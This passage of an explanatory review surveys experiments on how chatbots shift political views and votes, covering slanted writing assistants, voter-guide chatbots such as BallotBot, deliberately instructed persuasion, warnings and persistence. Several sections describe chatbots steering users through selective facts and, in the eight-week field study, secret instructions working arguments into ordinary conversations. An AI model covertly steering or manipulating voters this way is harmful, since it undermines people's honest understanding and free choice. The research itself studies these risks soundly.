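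The neutral model's effect bears most directly on unintended influence. On the liberal issues, apartment zoning and a wildlife law of 1900, it moved both Democrats and Republicans towards support, and the liberal model moved them no further. The cause could be a slant in GPT-3.5 itself. Or most people may like a wildlife law once they know what it does, as Fisher and colleagues suggest, noting that conservatives may approve of its criminal penalties. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group that learned about the issues from a source other than the chatbot.

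About 54 percent of the people who talked to a partisan model recognised that it was biased, and their views shifted about as much as those of people who did not. This evidence is weaker than a test of randomised warnings would provide, because people judged the bias after the conversation, and a more forceful model may have been both more persuasive and easier to recognise as biased. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected on a few measures, but the researchers treat this only as a hypothesis.

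### Why a summary or a suggestion might change a view

The simplest explanation is that people learn something. In the history experiment, participants only read summaries, so the content must have been enough to change their views. The budget conversations also support this explanation. The partisan and neutral models used much the same persuasion techniques but stressed different considerations, with the conservative model talking more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. When participants asked about the obscure issues, four in five began with some version of "What is it?", and people who know nothing about a subject have little basis for questioning the first facts they are given.

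Learning new information does not fully explain the results of the writing experiments. PsyPost reports that suggestions during writing shifted people's views more than a static list of arguments did. If only the information mattered, the list should have worked about as well. Jakesch and colleagues also argue against learning because their assistants affected people's posts from the first sentence, while new information should have changed minds gradually. This argument is less convincing because people can accept a suggestion in the first sentence whatever they believe, and the researchers measured attitudes only at the end.

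People might also take the text as a norm, a guide to what a sensible person would say. Participants did respect the assistants. Even when the model contradicted their view, only 15 percent said it lacked knowledge or expertise. But people can think a source is well informed without wanting to fit in with it, and Jakesch and colleagues found little sign in the comments that participants felt obliged to agree. Some people in the budget experiment argued with the chatbot. None of these experiments included a proper test, which would show everyone the same suggestions and tell a random half that they reflected what most people write.

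The remaining explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment and in interviews with 19 new participants, who watched replays of their own writing. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others added examples from their own lives to points the AI had raised. Most felt in control because they could reject any sentence, but they could choose only among the ideas the assistant offered.

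The session records show the same pattern. People who had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. Part of this link may run the other way, because an assistant that continues a user's text will suggest more about loneliness to someone already writing about it. Random assignment gives firmer evidence for the posts as a whole. People given the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people who wrote unaided, and people given the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and family.

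Self-persuasion probably adds to the effect of reading the suggestions rather than replacing it. According to PsyPost, attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of participants in the later experiments who accepted none of the suggested text, which seems to count against self-persuasion. But these people had still read the suggestions. Some may have built on the ideas in their own words, as Bhat and colleagues observed, and others may have learned from them.

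Default summaries are probably a greater concern for election results than default writing assistants, because summaries are likely to be much the same for every reader, while a writing assistant mostly works from what the writer already thinks.

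## Chatbots used as voter guides

Some researchers have built chatbots to help people vote. These chatbots draw on a fixed set of election documents that their designers chose for accuracy and balance. Although they differ from default chatbots, they help show how a chatbot affects votes when its designers have tried to remove political slant.

### How a voter guide finds its answers

When a voter in Maryland asks for the registration deadline, a general chatbot may answer from out-of-date training data, or search the web and rely on whatever it finds. On the eve of the 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

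The University of Maryland is studying a chatbot called VIOLETS, which bases every answer on a collection of official documents. As *VIOLETS System Architecture* describes, the software first turns the voter's question into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the software can compare the question with each passage in the collection:

**similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)**

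Here q is the list for the question and p is the list for a passage. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The software picks the seven highest-scoring passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. In this case VIOLETS gives October 13, 2026 and links to the state's election website. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

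Retrieval makes outdated and invented answers less likely, but it doesn't guarantee balance. Somebody has to choose the documents, and the wording of a question affects which passages the software retrieves. A voter who asks only about the risks of rent control will mostly get passages about risks.

### BallotBot and California's ballot measures

The most detailed test of a voter-guide chatbot took place in California before the November 2024 election. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 voters and randomly assigned each to one of three ballot measures. Proposition 32 would have raised the minimum wage to $18 an hour, Proposition 33 would have let local governments expand rent control, and Proposition 36 increased penalties for some theft and drug crimes.

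Half of the participants could consult BallotBot, which ran on GPT-4o mini and used only the state's official voter guide. The other half could read the guide as a web page. Both groups had the same information, so the experiment measured the effect of getting it from a chatbot.

In the first survey, participants answered five quiz questions with the chatbot or guide open beside them. About a week later, they took a second quiz without it. After the election, they reported in a third survey whether and how they had voted. The 95 percent confidence intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

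| Outcome | Effect of BallotBot (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth questions correct, source open | +13.7 | 11.2 to 16.2 |
| Basic questions correct, source open | −0.9 | −3.8 to 2.0 |
| Questions correct a week later, no source | −0.3 | −3.6 to 3.0 |
| Highly certain of a wrong answer, in-depth questions | −13.6 | −16.7 to −10.5 |
| Voted on the assigned measure | −0.7 | −5.2 to 3.8 |
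| Voted for president | −2.3 | −5.8 to 1.2 |
| Voted yes on Proposition 32 | +1.0 | −10.0 to 12.0 |
| Voted yes on Proposition 33 | +8.6 | −4.7 to 21.9 |
| Voted yes on Proposition 36 | +9.0 | −3.3 to 21.3 |

The large gain on in-depth questions mostly shows that BallotBot made facts easier to look up. Users pasted the quiz question into about a third of their messages. A week later, without the chatbot, they knew no more than the people who had read the guide.

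BallotBot also roughly halved overconfidence, and Ash and colleagues conclude that it made people better at judging their own performance. But they defined overconfidence as high certainty in a wrong answer, and BallotBot roughly halved the number of wrong answers too. Overconfidence would have fallen by about that much even if people had been just as certain of their remaining mistakes.

BallotBot seemed to make people more curious. When participants could look up a question of their own, those with the chatbot spent 80 percent longer on it than those with the guide, but were no more likely to find the answer. About 12 percent of chatbot users also opened information about another measure, compared with 7 percent of guide users.

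A sample conversation in the paper shows that a chatbot can give a lopsided answer even when its source is balanced. When a user asked about the controversies over Proposition 32, BallotBot said that the effect on jobs would probably be minimal but that possible job losses remained "a significant concern". The user had to ask another question before BallotBot added that, according to the state's analyst, the number of jobs might also rise.

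### What BallotBot was too small to detect

None of the effects on voting is statistically significant, but the confidence intervals are too wide to support Ash and colleagues' description of the vote choice results as generally indicating a null effect. For Proposition 33, the data are compatible with anything from BallotBot lowering support by 5 points to raising it by 22.

Only 913 people completed the third survey in the BallotBot experiment, which left between 218 and 262 votes to analyse for each measure. To have an 80 percent chance of being detected, an effect would have had to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or about 16 to 19 points. Kalla and Broockman found an effect of 3.2 points for campaign contact on ballot measures. The BallotBot sample was so small that the experiment would probably have missed an effect even three times that size.

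Much smaller effects can decide an election. Proposition 32 lost 51 percent to 49, and it would have passed if 1.4 percent of voters had switched from no to yes. Detecting an effect of that size would have taken more than 30,000 participants for that measure alone.

The two larger estimates, of higher yes votes on Propositions 33 and 36, don't suggest a lean to the left or right, because expanding rent control is usually a left-wing cause and tougher sentencing a right-wing one. The turnout results are more precise, but 93 percent of the comparison group said they had voted for president, which left BallotBot little room to raise turnout. The registry entry for *BallotBot* describes only two survey waves, and the voting data come from a third, so the results on voting are best treated as exploratory.

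### Guides to candidates and parties

A second American experiment tested a chatbot that could help people choose candidates using data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American politics. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas took part during the 2024 campaign. Some used the chatbot, and the comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred.

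According to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), people who used the chatbot expressed a stronger intention to vote and more positive feelings towards supporters of the opposing party. Stanford Impact Labs reports the direction of these effects but not their size. The team that evaluated the chatbot had also built it.

The effect on intention to vote is consistent with BallotBot's unclear effect on turnout, because many people who intend to vote never do. The comparison groups also differed. One group read an official guide, which probably prepares people to vote better than some of the sources the other group chose.

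The Ballotpedia experiment also found that the chatbot's users chose candidates who were closer to their own policy preferences. The most obvious explanation is that they found candidates who suited them, but people also sometimes pick a candidate first and then adopt that candidate's policies. Comparing people's choices with policy preferences recorded before they used the chatbot would rule out the second explanation.

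Participants rated the guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) reports that users also praised a German chatbot given to 331 people before the 2024 European Parliament election. Good ratings make voters more likely to use such a tool, but they don't show whether it changes votes.

The political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues tested a chatbot on people who might seem easy to influence: nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 with no party affiliation. The chatbot asked about each person's priorities and explained where the parties stood, using party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Macdonald (2026) reports the results of the three experiments:

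- **Knowledge:** People became about 13 percentage points better at identifying the parties' positions on issues they cared about, and about 4 points better on other issues.
- **Party choice:** The chatbot had little effect on party preference or voting intention, and people did not start to identify with a party.
- **Turnout:** Macdonald gives no result for whether people went on to vote.

*Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), a preprint about the same chatbot, also reports weaker effects on vote preferences than on knowledge. Sevi suggests that American politics may be so polarised that young people did not want to align with a party even after learning what it stood for. Alternatively, shifts towards the Democrats and the Republicans may have cancelled each other out, although that wouldn't explain why so few people took up any party.

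### How information changes votes without slant

Suppose a voter wants more buses but plans to vote for candidate A in a city council race because she recognises the name. A chatbot correctly tells her that A would cut bus services and B would expand them, so she votes for B. The chatbot has changed her vote but not her preferences. This is called matching, which means helping a voter find the candidate who best fits the views she already has. Steering means pushing voters towards a candidate whether or not the candidate fits their views.

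Matching can also change who wins. Suppose 700 of 1,000 voters are closer to candidate A on policy and 300 are closer to candidate B, but they know so little about the candidates that each group splits its votes evenly between the two. The table compares a guide that only matches voters to candidates with one that only steers them.

| | No guide | Matching guide | Steering guide |
|---|---|---|---|
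| Votes for A among the 700 closer to A | 350 | 490 | 406 |
| Votes for A among the 300 closer to B | 150 | 90 | 174 |
| Total votes for A | 500 | 580 | 580 |
| Voters who chose the closer candidate | 500 | 700 | 532 |

Both guides turn a tie into a win for A with 580 votes, so the result alone can't show which guide the voters used. But among the 300 people closer to B, the matching guide moves voters away from A, while the steering guide moves them towards A.

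### What a matching experiment found in Britain

The best evidence on matching voters to parties comes from voting advice applications, online questionnaires that rank parties by how closely they agree with the user. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues studied one during Britain's 2024 general election. All 3,350 voters in the study answered 25 policy questions, but only half saw their ranking. The researchers therefore knew which party the tool would have put first for the other half.

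Seeing the ranking raised the intention to vote for the top-ranked party by 3.7 percentage points immediately afterwards. The effect on actual votes was 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant, but it was 6.7 points among people who had been undecided. In the Change Research poll, undecided people were less likely than others to expect to ask a chatbot about candidates.

Germann and colleagues then reanalysed the same data the way most earlier studies had, by counting how many people changed their vote, and found no effect, even among the undecided. A ranking can persuade one person to switch parties and another to stay with a party they were about to leave, so the two effects can cancel out in a count of switchers. An experiment that doesn't record which party suits each voter could therefore miss the effect of matching entirely.

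The tool had no detectable effect on turnout. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* summarises a meta-analysis of 22 studies that had concluded such tools significantly increase turnout. Self-selection may explain the difference, since many of the earlier studies did not assign the tool at random.

### Data that could separate matching from steering

A similar experiment could test a default chatbot. Researchers would need to record each voter's policy views before the conversation and have experts establish the candidates' positions without using the chatbot. They would then assign the chatbot at random and ask people how they voted. For a race between two candidates, the calculation would be:

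**vote for A = α + β₁ × chatbot + β₂ × match + β₃ × (chatbot × match)**

"Chatbot" is 1 for people who used the chatbot and 0 for others. "Match" is +1 for voters closer to A and −1 for voters closer to B. The coefficient β₃ measures matching, and β₁ measures any push towards A that both groups share. In the example above, the matching guide has a β₃ of 20 percentage points and a β₁ of zero, while the steering guide has a β₃ of zero and a β₁ of 8 percentage points.

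A chatbot can push voters on both sides in the same direction without being slanted. If it accurately reports that candidate A has a fraud conviction, for example, voters on both sides may turn against A. Researchers would therefore also need the conversations to check whether the chatbot's claims were true and whether it mentioned candidate B's faults as readily as A's.

A chatbot can also steer voters while appearing only to match them with candidates. It might talk so much about crime that a voter who cared mainly about housing chooses a candidate based on crime instead, and she would still agree with that candidate on something. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people beforehand how much each issue matters to them. Questionnaires have a similar weakness. Germann and colleagues note that the quality of a questionnaire's advice depends on which policy questions its designers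 select.

Some voters want help with tactics rather than policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter who asked Claude about her ballot, wanted to know how to help stop Spencer Pratt, the Republican candidate for mayor. Claude recommended Karen Bass over another candidate, Nithya Raman. If Taylor had agreed more with Raman on policy, the formula would have counted good tactical advice as a mismatch.

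### Why low-profile contests are the hardest case

Most voters in a presidential election already know which party they prefer, so a chatbot can do little to help them find a candidate who shares their views or to steer their choice. In a primary or a school board race, where party labels don't help, a chatbot can do the most good by helping voters find such a candidate, but it can also do the most harm by steering them.

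These are also the contests where researchers would find it hardest to tell the two apart. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* points out that candidates from the same party often agree on most policies, and that nobody has systematically documented their positions. Without a record of where the candidates stand, researchers can't work out which one suits a voter.

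The same gap affects the chatbots. BallotBot had an official guide with several pages on each measure, but it still answered about 11 percent of messages by saying it could not find the information. A chatbot voter guide for a school board race might have to give that answer much more often. A general chatbot that searches the web is more likely to find something, but its source may be one candidate's own website.

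## Deliberate persuasion as a comparison, and how long its effects last

In the best-known experiments on chatbots and voters, researchers instruct the chatbot to argue for a candidate or a policy, whereas designers of voter guides try to keep a chatbot from taking sides.

People often cite these experiments as evidence about everyday use. The experiments are large and randomised, and use models that the public also uses. News coverage can make the experiments sound more general than they are. The Science News headline *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, for example, leaves out that researchers had told the chatbots whom to support.

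The experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation, given that one takes place. Researchers choose the topic, pay people to discuss it and tell the chatbot which side to argue for. In everyday use, a voter may never raise the topic, and a default chatbot may give both sides if she does. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on the influence of default chatbots than to an estimate of it. Everyday use could still have a larger effect in some cases. Velez and colleagues point out that participants usually talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot, while real users may trust the one they know, and that chatbot may draw on earlier conversations and talk with them over several weeks.

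### Three elections and a ballot measure

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots instructed to persuade voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Nature, December 2025). In the US experiment, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to their vote and explained why. A chatbot randomly assigned to support Harris or Trump then used these answers in a three-round conversation.

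Nobody in the three election experiments talked to a neutral chatbot, so the main results are differences between people who talked to chatbots supporting opposite sides.

| Election | Participants | Gap in candidate preference (0 to 100) | Gap in vote intention (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
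| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The Canadian and Polish gaps are for chatbots that were free to use facts and evidence. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so one chatbot alone would have a smaller effect. In the United States, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot.

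News reports often quote a US shift of 3.9 points, which is how far Trump supporters moved towards Harris on the 100-point preference scale after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot. This figure is unrelated to the 3.9-point change in Biden's lead in *Hidden Persuaders*, which came from counting how many people leaned each way.

The US chatbots also affected how likely people said they were to vote. Supporters of each candidate put their chance of voting about 2 points higher, out of 100, after talking to a chatbot backing their candidate than after talking to one backing the opponent. The difference was 4 to 5 points among those who had not already said they were certain to vote. If those intentions led to votes, an instructed chatbot could help a candidate without changing anyone's preference.

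The effects were smallest in the US presidential race, where most voters already had firm views. Lin and colleagues found a much larger effect on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Among 193 people without strong views on it, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points more supportive on a 100-point scale than those who talked to one arguing for a no vote. The sample was small, but Kalla and Broockman found the same contrast for campaign contact.

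### What makes an instructed chatbot persuasive

Most of the effect seems to depend on facts, or on claims that sound like facts. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap in candidate preference fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the chatbot supporting the Polish candidate Karol Nawrocki moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent.

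A much larger British project reached a similar conclusion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Conversations with the leading models of the time moved ratings 8.6 to 11.8 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with having no persuasive conversation.

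Telling the chatbots to focus on information raised their average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

These results matter for default chatbots because ordinary political answers also consist largely of facts. A voter who asks how rent control works gets much of what makes a chatbot effective when it is instructed to persuade, although a balanced answer would push her in both directions. A single answer may also be enough to influence her. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, reading one 200-word persuasive message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

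Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness on the same task. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to differences in how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training on text. If they are right, an update can make a chatbot considerably more persuasive without making it bigger, which could magnify the effect of any slant it has.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

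Comparing chatbots with advertisements helps show how much of a measured effect comes from the chatbot and how much from the way researchers measure it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made this comparison with models from 2025 in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In their first experiment, they asked each of 12,988 Americans about either letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition rate at state colleges or raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The chatbots argued for the tuition policy and against the higher minimum wage.

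On tuition, the chatbots moved a net 20.3 percent of people to their side, compared with 13.5 percent for a 30-to-60-second video of a person making the case. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved a net 13.6 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for an advertisement. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault turned the video into a blank page, so the researchers had to adapt a result from an earlier study.

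Chen, Kalla and Le asked about a single policy, straight after a short video, and counted anyone who moved from neutral to slight agreement as a new supporter. Those choices would enlarge the effect of any message, so the 13.5 percent of viewers their video moved cannot be compared directly with the average shift of 0.7 percentage points in vote intention that Coppock and colleagues found for campaign advertisements. The ratio of the chatbots' effect to the videos' effect, about 1.5 on tuition and 2.3 on the minimum wage, is therefore more informative than the chatbots' 20.3 percent on tuition. Even the ratio partly reflects time and attention, since the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

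The models' effects differed less from one another than from the video's effect. On tuition, the effects ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. A second experiment, with 6,157 people and mostly newer models, tested arguments on both sides of each policy. Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

The instruction to concentrate on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Facts may still be what persuades people, but the same instruction can affect models differently.

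### Warnings weaken the effect

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured how much a warning of bias reduces a chatbot's persuasiveness. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that "Buy American" policies make the country richer. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also showed OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then tried to change participants' minds in three rounds of conversation.

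Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 percent. People who saw the strongest warning stayed interested in the conversation, and they wrote and argued more.

The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 28 percent. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people who had just agreed with a mistaken view, and some of them would probably have agreed less strongly when asked again, even without a conversation. If that accounted for 0.20 points of the fall in agreement in each group, the warning would have cut persuasion from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34 percent.

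A short warning can reduce a chatbot's persuasive effect without saying that it favours a party. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told participants that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings like this reduced attitude change by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 59). Adding which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

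Warnings may be less effective when a default chatbot favours one side through its choice of facts, much as they failed with slanted autocomplete suggestions. They can also help people keep their misconceptions when the chatbot is right. This happened in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, where the chatbot argued for the mainstream view among economists.

Participants' beliefs about the chatbot therefore affect how far a result applies to everyday use. According to the supplementary material for Lin and colleagues' paper, the US participants were told the AI was neutral and learned about its instructions in a debriefing, although Nature Asia (2025) reported that people in the experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. The US participants' state of mind was closer to an ordinary user's than the press account suggests, and the US effects might have been smaller if they had known the AI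 would try to persuade them.

### How to calculate what remains

Researchers can calculate persistence, the last factor in the chain, from two surveys:

**persistence = difference between the groups at the later survey ÷ difference between the groups straight after the conversation**

Both differences need a comparison group. In the hypothetical experiment below, some people talk to a chatbot that argues for rent control and others have a placebo chat. Over the next month, news about rising rents increases support in both groups.

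| Average support for rent control (0 to 100) | Before | Straight after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbot | 50 | 60 | 59 |
| Placebo chat | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| Difference | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The effect fell from 8 points to 4, so half of it persisted. Researchers who followed only the first group would see that people had kept 9 of the 10 points they gained and would report that 90 percent of the effect persisted. If the news had instead reduced support for rent control, they would have underestimated how much persisted.

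Lin and colleagues contacted their US participants again more than a month later, and 84 percent responded. Their preregistered method measured how well each person's immediate change predicted their later change, rather than comparing the two groups. For candidate preference, the coefficient was 0.34, which means that if one person had initially moved 10 points more than another, their remaining change was about 3.4 points larger on average. Lin and colleagues conclude that about a third of the effect lasted. When they assumed that all nonrespondents had returned to their original views, the estimate fell to a quarter.

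This method has more statistical power than comparing the groups, but it counts any lasting change as persuasion, including change that came from thinking about the candidates while answering the questions. Lin and colleagues argue that little else could have changed people's views during an eight-minute conversation, and they support the method with simulations. In those simulations, however, the chatbot causes all of each person's immediate change, so the results can't show what happens when part of the change has another cause.

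Comparing the groups gave a less certain result. About 26 percent of the effect on candidate preference remained, an amount the researchers could not distinguish from zero. For vote intention, the gap in support for Harris was still 3.0 percentage points, almost as large as at first, while the gap in support for Trump had shrunk from 2.2 points to 0.04. Both later estimates have margins of error of about 2.5 points, so the experiment was too small to measure how much of either effect lasted or to establish that one lasted longer than the other.

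### A slanted chatbot followed for nine weeks

The most detailed record of an effect fading comes from a pilot that Velez and colleagues ran before their main eight-week experiment. In late July 2026, they randomly assigned 4,423 people to one of two versions of their chatbot. One had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other had instructions to give a balanced account. The instructions applied only when social media came up, but the researchers paid people to discuss it.

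Participants answered five questions about social media while the instructions were active and again in six later surveys. The researchers combined the answers into one index.

| Survey | Effect of the slanted version (SD) | Share of the first effect |
|---|---|---|
| Week 3, instructions active | 0.17 | 100% |
| Week 6 | 0.10 | 58% |
| Week 8 | 0.06 | 36% |
| Week 9 | 0.07 | 39% |
| Week 10 | 0.08 | 48% |
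| Week 11 | 0.06 | 35% |
| Final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions ended | 0.03 | 16% |

The effect clearly declined between the first survey and the last, but how much remained is harder to tell. After week 6, only the week 10 estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the final estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to almost two-thirds of the original. The small rise in week 10 and the drop at the end could both be due to chance.

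The effects differed across the five questions. The slanted version made people less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and more than half of that effect remained in week 11. The effect on views about whether social media does more good than harm was smaller and had disappeared by then. The slanted version had no significant effect in any survey on support for banning social media for children under 16, the question most like something people might vote on. A chatbot can apparently change what people think experts believe without changing which policy they support.

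The comparison group talked to a balanced chatbot, so the pilot measures the effect of slant. That comparison is useful for studying unintended influence, but it leaves out any effect the balanced conversation had on people's views. The researchers did not preregister the pilot, so they could have chosen their analysis after seeing the data. The slant was also deliberate and probably stronger than in most default chatbots, since the researchers instructed the model not to volunteer any harms.

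### What survived an election

An election can itself change the attitudes researchers are trying to follow. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,432 registered US voters in the twelve days before the 2024 presidential election. Most talked to a chatbot, and about a tenth read an article written by AI. In a random half of the conditions, the material rebutted false rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls. In the other conditions, it covered unrelated subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read real articles that repeated the rumours.

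The rebuttals reduced belief in the rumours and increased trust in the election. Between November 11 and 15, the researchers surveyed 4,385 people again. Those who had received the rebuttals still believed the rumours less, but their gain in trust had shrunk.

Linegar and colleagues suggest that the election result explains the difference. Supporters of the winner usually become more confident that the vote was fair, and supporters of the loser become less confident, whether or not they talked to the chatbot. Without a comparison group in the second survey, a Trump supporter's new confidence might have looked like a lasting effect of the rebuttal. The gap between the groups can also close because the comparison group's confidence rises, even if nobody forgets what the chatbot told them.

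As in the social media pilot, the effect on belief in specific claims lasted better than the effect on a broader attitude. The article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, which suggests that the information mattered more than the conversation.

### Comparing the follow-ups

The following figures show what share of the effect remained in each study that reported it. The 2025 study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues is the experiment on immigrants' access to public benefits.

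| Study | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) | Public benefits for immigrants | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British political issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump | More than a month | 34% within individuals, 26% between groups |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | Social media and mental health | Three weeks | 58% |
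| Velez and colleagues, pilot | Social media and mental health | About nine weeks | 16% |

After about a month, a quarter to a little over half of the effect of deliberate persuasion remained. The lowest figure at that point is for support for a presidential candidate, but the studies differ too much to show that candidate preferences return to normal faster than policy views. Velez and colleagues planned a second follow-up to their main experiment, four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the effect of the secret steering was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long the much larger effect of their single open conversation lasted.

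### Would repeated exposure add up?

If a third to a half of an effect lasts a month, someone who talks to a chatbot every week will still be under the influence of earlier conversations when the next one starts. Suppose each conversation moves a voter by one point and 40 percent of that is left after four weeks. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 80 percent survives from one week to the next. With a conversation each week, the total just after the eighth one would be:

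**1 + 0.80 + 0.80² + … + 0.80⁷ ≈ 4.2 points**

The total would level off at about 5 points, because by then the voter would lose as much each week as she gained. This assumes that the eighth conversation is as persuasive as the first. If it repeats the same arguments, it may only restore the original one point. A default chatbot could fall anywhere between these cases. A voter who asks about the wealth tax every week will soon have heard the main arguments, but one who asks about a different issue each time may get new facts with the same slant.

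Repetition could also weaken the effect. The experiments with warnings suggest that people resist once they suspect a bias, and regular users have more chances to notice one. Of the experiments in this section, only Velez and colleagues' main study repeated the persuasion over several weeks, and its weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect built up.

None of these studies followed people after political conversations with a default chatbot, so we can only guess whether their persistence figures apply to unintended influence. A voter might remember an answer she asked for better than an argument researchers paid her to consider, or she might forget a passing remark in an ordinary answer within days.

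Finding out would take a very large experiment. If a default chatbot moved attitudes by 0.05 SD and 40 percent of that remained after a month, the remaining effect would be 0.02 SD. An experiment with two equal groups would need about 78,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If people's earlier answers explained three-quarters of the variation in their later ones, about 20,000 would be enough, provided they all answered the follow-up survey.

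## Field evidence from weeks of ordinary use

An experiment with one arranged conversation can't show how a chatbot affects someone who uses it for weeks and chooses the topics. The closest test so far is the field experiment in which Velez and colleagues secretly steered a chatbot for eight weeks.

### How the eight-week experiment worked

In June and July 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, using addresses from state voter files. Only 4,423 people enrolled, or about one in 1,100. The enrollees who took part in the main experiment were more politically active and further left than the three states' registered voters as a whole. Sixty-one percent had voted in 2022, compared with 48 percent of all registered voters, and 52 percent were Democrats, compared with 39 percent.

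Participants used a chatbot platform the researchers had built to resemble products such as ChatGPT. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option, and could search the web and talk aloud. People who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip or looking up economic data, so that they would be familiar with the chatbot before any steering on the main issue began.

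In early August, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For 1,422 of them, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to work a brief argument against their prior view of universal basic income into conversations that already touched on related subjects. Another 1,106 people kept the unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 also kept it, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of a basic income. The other two groups had a placebo chat about autumn in that survey.

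The researchers chose basic income as the issue to give the steering a good chance of working. American politicians rarely discuss it, so many voters have no firm view. It also relates to jobs, money and automation, which come up in everyday conversations more often than abortion or gun control.

### How often the argument reached people

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the steered group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had seen any mention of a basic income. They then added an economics story to the platform's daily news summary and, a week later, suggested conversation topics about money and the economy. All three groups received both, so the comparison between groups remained fair.

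By the end, 60 percent of the steered group had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the new features would have taken another 11 weeks.

The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of the steered group's conversations. People averaged about 65 conversations each, so if every conversation had been equally likely to include a mention, about 89 percent of people would have seen at least one. The actual share was much lower because some people often talked about money and work and others hardly ever did.

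The chatbot also sometimes mentioned a basic income without arguing for or against it. When it was supposed to oppose the policy, it often described the benefits before expressing doubts. On average, the policy came up in 3.0 conversations per person when the chatbot was supposed to promote it, and in 1.8 when the chatbot was supposed to oppose it.

### What eight weeks of steering changed

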